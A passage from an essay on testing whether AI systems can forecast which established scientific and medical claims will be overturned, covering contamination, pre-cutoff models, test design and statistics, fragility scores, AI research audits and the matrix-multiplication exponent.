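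Claude Opus 4.5's training data extend past the start of the Winter window, so it may have seen the answers to some Winter questions. Its accuracy on questions about whether a trial would meet a stated goal fell from 80% in the Winter set to 58% in the Summer set. Wang and colleagues present this drop as a sign of contamination, but most of it probably came from harder questions, because GPT-5, which they treat as uncontaminated on both sets, fell from 78% to 58%.

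### The nearest medical test

A new drug's failure in a trial doesn't overturn an accepted claim, so the closest medical test of whether AI can forecast reversals is the competition on established practices suggested earlier. Organisers could include ongoing trials of practices that a current guideline supports, and ask whether each trial will find the practice better than the alternative, worse or no different. CT Open already has a question type with these three answers. A result of "worse" or "no different" would count as a tentative medical reversal, subject to the same checks against systematic reviews as past cases.

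Whether a trial's result counts against an established practice depends on which side of the comparison the practice is on. If a trial tests whether patients can safely stop taking a standard drug, the comparator is the established practice of continuing it, so a finding that stopping is just as good counts against that practice.

There are too few three-answer questions so far to show much. Each published set has about 50, and the random forest's balanced accuracy fell from 79% on one set to 46% on the other. Forecasters would also have to judge observational studies, because many established practices are based on them. In preliminary experiments, Wang and colleagues found that giving models animal and observational studies made their forecasts worse.

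Even a good score would show only how well a forecaster can predict failure in a decisive test, for claims doubtful enough to be given one. That is still closer to predicting whether a consensus claim will be overturned than predicting whether a single psychology finding will replicate is.

### Models trained only on old text

Another way to prevent recall is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. It could then forecast the fate of claims from that time, and researchers could check the forecasts without waiting. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists several such projects. Some train a new model for each year, such as ChronoGPT, which was built to test financial forecasts and has versions with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. Others use much earlier cutoffs.

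| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Tokens of text | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 6.2% |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion | not tested |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 34.5% |

Tokens are words or parts of words. The last column comes from *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), which tested the models on historical events from before their cutoffs. An answer counted only if it gave the right year and correct details.

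Developers have mostly asked these models about history and technology. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, measured how unexpected nearly 5,000 historical events were to Talkie, and found that events after 1930 were more unexpected. They also tested whether such models could learn to write simple Python programs from examples. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026* reports that Talkie, when asked about 2026, described steamships that link London and New York in ten days. Talkie also said a second world war was unlikely.

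The closest work to forecasting overturned claims uses GPT-1900. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. But the developer chose these observations knowing that they had helped to overturn the old physics. A forecaster in 1900 would have had to pick them out from many other puzzles, most of which overturned nothing. *Hakken* (2026) uses past snapshots of the scientific literature to predict later discoveries, but not which accepted findings will fail. No project seems to have given a model trained only on text from before a cutoff date a list of claims accepted at that date, some later overturned and some not, and scored the probabilities it gave of each being overturned.

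The models may be too weak for such a test. On the harder questions of a school science test, TypewriterLM got 28% right, while guessing would get about 25%. Old text is scarce, and much of it contains scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that training on machine-scanned text was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The yearly models for 2000 to 2024 were trained on more modern text, but the largest has only about 4 billion parameters. If a weak model failed to foresee the WHI result, we would learn little about what a current model could have done with the same evidence.

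Later material also gets into the training data. Talkie can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some information about the United Nations. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a library catalogue that dated every volume of a long-running series by the year the series began. They detected leaks for at most 0.9% of later events in any model. But if a model recalls only a third of the events from before its cutoff, the test would also miss many leaks of later ones. Developers often use modern models to teach these models to follow instructions, which can also introduce modern ideas.

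### A test protocol

The most trustworthy test has to wait for new outcomes. For consensus claims in medicine, it could work as follows.

1. Choose 200 claims at random from a complete list, such as all the strong recommendations in a set of current guidelines. This includes claims that everyone expects to hold as well as doubtful ones.
2. Write a resolution rule for each claim, as in the hormone example, and register the claims and rules publicly before anyone makes a forecast.
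3. Search for results that are already public, as CT Open does, and replace any claim that has one.
4. Freeze the model, the prompt and the documents it receives. If the model's weights are not available, record its exact version and collect every answer within a few days. When Fezzi requested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google's service supplied version 3.6.
5. Ask separately for the chance that a decisive test will report by the deadline and the chance that the claim will fail such a test.
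6. Record a base-rate forecast for each claim. On the same day, collect forecasts from a panel of specialists and outside statisticians who see the same documents but not the model's answers.
7. Name one main entry per team and one main score in advance. At the end, publish every forecast and every score, including those of entries that did badly.

A model frozen in 2026 will be obsolete long before 2036. Organisers could let new models enter each year, collect their forecasts for claims that have not yet been overturned, and score each model only on what happens after it enters. They could also score forecasts of test results as trial results are published, before the final deadline.

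### Ten cases in two hundred

Even a well-run test will include few overturned claims to learn from. If 5% of the 200 claims are overturned in ten years, there will be only ten. As shown earlier, a constant 5% forecast would then have a Brier score of 0.0475, so even a perfect forecaster could beat it by only that much.

Suppose a skilled forecaster gives 40 of the claims a 15% chance of being overturned and the other 160 a 2.5% chance. If these probabilities are well calibrated, about six of the 40 and about four of the 160 will be overturned. The forecast would be very useful to anyone deciding what to re-test, since a fifth of the claims would contain most of the failures. Its AUC is about 0.71, close to Claude's on the later cancer trials, yet its expected Brier score is 0.045, only 0.0025 better than the constant forecast's.

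Over 200 claims, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0023. The skilled forecaster would do worse than the constant forecast about one time in eight, and a test would need about 1,300 claims to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant advantage. With ten failures, the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.71 runs from roughly 0.53 to 0.89. If several claims share a flaw and are overturned together, the evidence is even weaker.

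Small calibration errors can also give a model a poor score even when it ranks outcomes well. In one analysis, Fezzi excluded trials that had stopped for reasons other than lack of benefit, which left 541 trials, 94% of them completed. The four models ranked these trials well, with AUCs from 0.76 to 0.93, though recall and the leaked patient numbers helped. But their Brier scores ranged from 0.089 to 0.201, all worse than the 0.057 from a constant forecast. After Fezzi rescaled the probabilities using known outcomes, all four models beat the constant forecast. For consensus claims, the outcomes needed for such a correction would not be known for years.

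Trials of established practices would provide evidence much faster because failures are more common. At the 24% failure rate in the larger catalogue, only about 230 trials would give the same 80% chance of a significant result for a forecaster equally good at separating failures from survivors. Three leading journals alone could supply that many in about two years.

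## When a fragility estimate is good enough to act on

A forecaster that did well in such a test would still be wrong about many individual claims. How much those errors matter depends on how people use the forecasts. An error that leads a funder to repeat a sound study costs the funder some money, which is less serious than a doctor harming a patient by stopping a treatment that works.

### Five false alarms in six

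Suppose specialists accept 1,000 claims about treatments, each will get a decisive test within ten years, and 50 will fail. A system flags 70% of the claims that will fail and 20% of the rest.

| | Will fall | Will stand | Total | Share that will fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 35 | 190 | 225 | 16% |
| Not flagged | 15 | 760 | 775 | 2% |
| All claims | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

Most of the flags are false alarms because sound claims outnumber unsound ones 19 to 1. A flag multiplies a claim's odds of being overturned by 3.5 (0.70 / 0.20), which raises them only from 0.053 to 0.18.

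The flags are still very useful to someone choosing what to replicate. Testing all 225 flagged claims would expose 35 failures, about one for every six tests, compared with about 11, or one in 20, if the 225 claims were chosen at random.

But if doctors abandoned all 225 treatments, they would give up 190 that work to get rid of 35 that don't. That would be worthwhile only if keeping an unsound treatment did more than five times as much harm as dropping a sound one. A flagged claim would be more likely to be overturned than to hold up only if the system wrongly flagged less than 4% of the sound claims while still catching 70% of the unsound ones.

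The hypothetical system is also better than the real ones. Its AUC is about 0.83 if scores for the two groups of claims follow bell curves of equal width. SCORE's human forecasters had a median AUC of 0.76 for single findings. With that AUC and the same rate of false alarms, a system would catch 28 of the 50 claims, and 13% of its flags would be right. Automated forecasters have not consistently reached even the Center for Open Science's target of a Brier score below 0.20.

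### What each use requires

| Use | Cost of acting on a claim that is sound | Is a 16% chance enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to replicate | the price of one study | usually |
| Directing large trials | millions of dollars and years of work | if a lot depends on the answer |
| Revising guidelines | patients lose a treatment that works | to review the evidence early, not to change the advice |
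| Advising the public | people stop treatments that work | no |

For a trial, a funder can compare the cost with the expected gain. Suppose a trial costs $40 million, and showing that a common treatment does not work would save $300 million. At a 16% chance of failure the expected saving is $48 million, so the trial is worth running. At the 5% base rate it is $15 million, and the money would do more good elsewhere. (This ignores the value of confirming that a treatment works, which may be considerable.)

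For a treatment already in use, let *L* be the harm of dropping it if it works and *G* the gain from dropping it if it doesn't. Dropping it makes sense when

p / (1 − p) > L / G

where *p* is the chance that it doesn't work. The threshold is high for a drug that keeps seriously ill people alive. It is lower for a pill that healthy people take only to prevent disease, especially one with known side effects. In 1998, an estimate near 50% could have justified advising women to wait for the WHI result before starting hormones for their hearts alone.

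These decisions also need different probabilities when some claims may never be tested. Funders should rank claims by the chance of failing *if tested*, since they have no reason to duplicate a trial whose results are due soon. A guideline committee planning its next revision needs the full estimate, the chance that a claim will be tested and fail, because it will have to respond when results arrive. A patient needs to know the chance that the treatment doesn't work, whether or not anyone tests it.

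Abel Brodeur, an economist who founded the Institute for Replication, told Science Friday's *Why so many studies can't be replicated* (2026) that he doesn't believe a new result until other researchers have found something similar three, four or five times. This simple rule protects well against a lucky result, but a reader who followed it in 1996 would have wrongly believed that hormones protect the heart.

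### A credit score for science

Adam Russell, who conceived SCORE as a programme manager at DARPA, hoped for a kind of credit score for science. It would let officials see that one finding was solid enough to base a policy on, while another, as he told The New York Times, "might make for a book in the airport". Tim Errington of the Center for Open Science told Science Friday that DARPA uses a lot of social and behavioural research and wanted to know how much confidence to place in each result.

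Brian Nosek, who helped to lead the project, thinks the systems pick up some signal but are not ready. He told The New York Times (2026) that "it would have to get a lot more accurate to use on its own". That standard applies to using a score without other evidence. A score too weak to settle whether a claim is true can still help researchers decide which claims to replicate first, because the replications then check the score.

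The US National Institutes of Health may soon have a use for such a list. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, told the newspaper that the agency plans to identify key ideas in different fields and pay for their replication. Key ideas are much closer to consensus claims than most of the findings in SCORE. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of the agency's institutes, called the plans "painfully naïve" and said they would work only with expensive, long-term commitments.

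Other critics object to what the scores measure. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman distinguishes integrity filtering from epistemic filtering. Integrity filtering catches papers that fail basic requirements, such as having reproducible results and citing sources that exist, but a paper that meets them may still be wrong. Epistemic filtering treats features that a machine can detect as signs of good science. Hullman argues that the theory behind many of those features is disputed or incomplete, and that using them to screen out bad work will hold science back.

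Fragility estimates may also be biased against new fields, unknown authors and unusual methods. In Synthetic Markets, 24 of the 41 features describe a paper's references and citations, its journal or its authors, so a newcomer could get a lower score than a famous professor for the same study. New fields have few past replications to train a model on, and SCORE left out qualitative research.

An organiser can test for part of this by changing the names and the journal on a paper and scoring it again. Unequal scores for whole fields are harder to judge. Claims in a new field have been tested less, so more of them may be wrong, and a well-calibrated system should give them higher fragility estimates. But it will also flag more of the new field's sound claims. When failure rates differ between two fields, an imperfect system generally cannot be equally well calibrated in both and also have the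 same false alarm rate in both.

### What publishing the scores would change

Companies have begun to publish such judgements. QED Science used an AI tool to rank the top 1% of preprints, and *Can AI Judge Study Quality?* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the list divided researchers. A published score can change how scientists write, what they test and what the public believes.

**Authors write to score well.** A study covered by ThePrint describes "paper laundering", in which an author has one language model rewrite a paper in a style that another model scores highly. The researchers warned that scientific writing could converge on whatever style earns high scores. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) raises a similar worry about AI in peer review. To guard against this, scorers can assess the data and study design instead of the prose, and check that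 rewording a paper doesn't change its score. However, authors can still run many analyses and report the one that scores best. Keeping the scoring method secret would make this harder, but then outsiders couldn't check the method.

Consensus claims are less exposed because no single author controls all the evidence. The people who word the claims could still protect them by hedging so heavily that almost nothing would count as overturning them.

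**Flagged claims get more tests.** Suppose a score is worthless, and 10% of claims would fail a decisive test whether or not the system flags them. Researchers test 60% of the flagged claims and 20% of the others. Ten years later, 6% of the flagged claims and 2% of the others have been overturned, so flagged claims seem three times as likely to be wrong. Many unsound claims that weren't flagged still stand because nobody has tested them.

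The remedy is to compare failure rates only among tested claims, and to test some unflagged claims chosen at random. The testers should not know the scores. But these random tests are expensive and rarely find a failure. In the example of 1,000 claims, 50 such tests would find about one failure on average, and more than a third of the time they would find none.

**People who benefit from doubt about a finding quote its fragility score.** A dispute in economics suggests how this could happen. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, an anonymous author posted an AI audit of 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists known for their work on inequality. Two AI agents checked each paper separately, and a third tried to refute the problems they reported. The audit listed 2,035 problems, 147 of them serious enough to change a headline number, and the economist Tyler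 Cowen publicised the results in *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* (2026).

*The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) reports that the anonymous author released no data or code, so nobody could check the audit. Zucman replied that his own data and code are public and called Cowen a "merchant of doubt", a term for people who cast doubt on the harms of smoking and on global warming. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who is otherwise hopeful about AI replication, thought the missing code justified ignoring the audit, because replications must be replicable.

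The audit also lacked a comparison group. In a separate exercise, Refine, a firm that verifies research, worked with *The Economist* to check 100 randomly chosen papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026. According to a passage quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026), the AI models and a human reviewer flagged 4,158 issues, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. That is about 42 issues per paper, compared with 15 in the papers by Saez and Zucman. The tools and definitions differed, so this does not show whose papers are better, but it suggests that a large count of problems means little until someone runs the same audit on ordinary papers.

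A published fragility estimate should likewise come with its method, its data and the average for comparable claims. It should also include the claim's chance of standing, which is 84% for a flagged claim in the example. But people who quote the score can leave all of that out, so "AI flags vaccine claim as doubtful" would be an accurate headline about a claim that is very likely true. Organisers could show the scores only to funders, but if the list leaked, it might do more damage than a public one.

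### Reasons that outsiders can check

Suppose specialists give a claim a 5% chance of being overturned and an AI system gives it 60%. Specialists are usually right about what they agree on, so the system's estimate alone should not persuade many people. That may not matter if the estimate is only helping to decide which claims to replicate first. When a mistake would do more harm, the system needs to supply an argument for its estimate.

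In 1996, a critic could have made a useful argument about hormones by naming the weakness of the observational studies, listing the studies that shared it and describing the result that would lower the fragility estimate. Ideally, the critic would also have made a prediction that others could soon check. For example, if healthier women were choosing hormones, users should also have died less often from causes that hormones could not affect, such as accidents. Researchers could have checked this in data they already had.

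Outsiders can first check whether the cited studies exist and support the argument. They can then change the input to describe the same studies as randomised trials, which should sharply lower the estimate. If the estimate hardly changes, the stated reason did not produce it. They can also count how many older claims with the same weakness were overturned, though there may be too few such claims to prove much.

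Checking a proposed flaw may be easier than finding one. In an experiment on economic theory papers, described in the article that Cowen quotes, Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University found that AI makes a suspected flaw easier to check but cannot yet reliably replace the human judgement that finds it. If a system names a specific flaw, critics can therefore examine it with little effort, whereas a 60% estimate alone gives them no specific flaw to check.

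### Rerunning the analysis

AI can also check a claim directly instead of forecasting what others will find. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, data and one claim from each of 180 SCORE studies. The model wrote and ran its own code five times per study, without seeing the original code.

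The model produced a usable result for 169 studies and reached the original conclusion in 80% of them. Its effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one in 24% and within 0.20 in 50%. Agreement was lower for studies whose original data were not available, where the model used data from a replication instead.

On the 82 studies that human analysts had already reanalysed, the model agreed with the original conclusion 95% of the time and the analysts 83% of the time. Holtdirk and colleagues do not conclude that the model was better, since the analysts could choose their own methods and the model may have stayed closer to the original paper. Agreement is also a poor measure of a checker, because a program that endorsed every claim without looking at the data would have agreed 100% of the time.

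A better test is whether a checker finds known errors. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a published paper's results by running its code and to look for coding errors that the organisers had already found but not made public. Some teams worked without AI, and some used ChatGPT as an assistant. In the AI-led teams, people had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, code or data themselves.

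| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| **Major errors found per team** | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The trial used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the last column is weak evidence about current models. The middle column is more worrying, because teams with an assistant reproduced the results about as often as teams without one but found fewer than half as many major errors. If people check less carefully when they have an assistant, a better assistant won't necessarily fix this.

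Language models can already check research on a scale that people could not match. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model on the data and code of 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them, or 78%. With so many articles flagged, the discrepancies would need sorting by how much they affect the main claim before anyone could use them to decide where to look first.

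Low cost is the main attraction. Holtdirk and colleagues capped model fees at $5 a run, or $25 for the five runs on each study. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 per study for reproductions at ten leading economics journals. The tasks differ, and the $25 excludes the work of preparing the data.

Cheap checks could be run after a forecast and before an expensive trial. Suppose an automated check finds serious problems in the evidence for 60% of the claims that will be overturned and 20% of those that will stand, and that its errors are unrelated to the forecaster's. Applied to the 225 flagged claims, it would pick out 21 of the 35 that will be overturned and 38 of the 190 that will stand. The share that will be overturned would rise from 16% to 36%. This list is much more useful to a funder of trials, but most of the treatments on it still work.

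All of these checks concern single papers, and most are reproductions, not replications. Rerunning the analyses in the hormone studies would mostly have confirmed their results, because the problem was not in the calculations.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

In November 2026, AI overturned a widespread expectation in mathematics without forecasting anything. The expectation concerned how many steps it takes to multiply two matrices, which here are square tables of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 steps, and later methods had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. The lowest possible exponent, written ω, cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

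The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that colleagues were often extremely confident that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, equals 2. They had little evidence for this. Aaronson was sceptical only because he saw no strong argument on either side. Opinions on the matter "boil down to a sense of how the world should be", according to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021). A forecaster would have seen the best known exponent fall for decades, which is consistent with a final value of 2 or one slightly higher.

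OpenAI's models settled the value of ω in two steps. In October they proved that ω is at most 9/4 (2.25). People soon confirmed this bound. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave a constructive proof, and Shpilka (2026) wrote an exposition with an explicit algorithm. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that ω is also at least 9/4.

Maier (2026) explains the second proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The proof starts by assuming that a faster method exists. That method could repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate result shows that these networks cannot shrink below a certain size, so the faster method cannot exist. The paper also gives a lower limit on the number of operations for tables of any particular size. Multiplying two tables with 10,000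 rows and columns takes at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, five for every entry in the answer.

Readers can accept the result without trusting OpenAI's record, because the main theorem is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On 5 December, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reported that outsiders had rebuilt the proof, which is more than 250,000 lines long, and that two independent checking programs had accepted it.

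Specialists knew that ω = 2 was an unproved conjecture, so it was never a consensus claim like the one about hormones and the heart. The case still shows how forecasts and proofs differ in their effect on expert disagreement. If a model had forecast in 2025 that ω = 2 had a 70% chance of being false, experts would have had to decide how much to trust the forecast, whereas the proof gave them both a reason to believe the result and a way to check it.

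Few empirical claims can be settled by AI alone. AI can find errors in the studies behind a medical practice, reanalyse their data and design a better trial, but somebody still has to treat the patients and wait for the results. A fragility estimate is most useful for deciding which of these trials to run.
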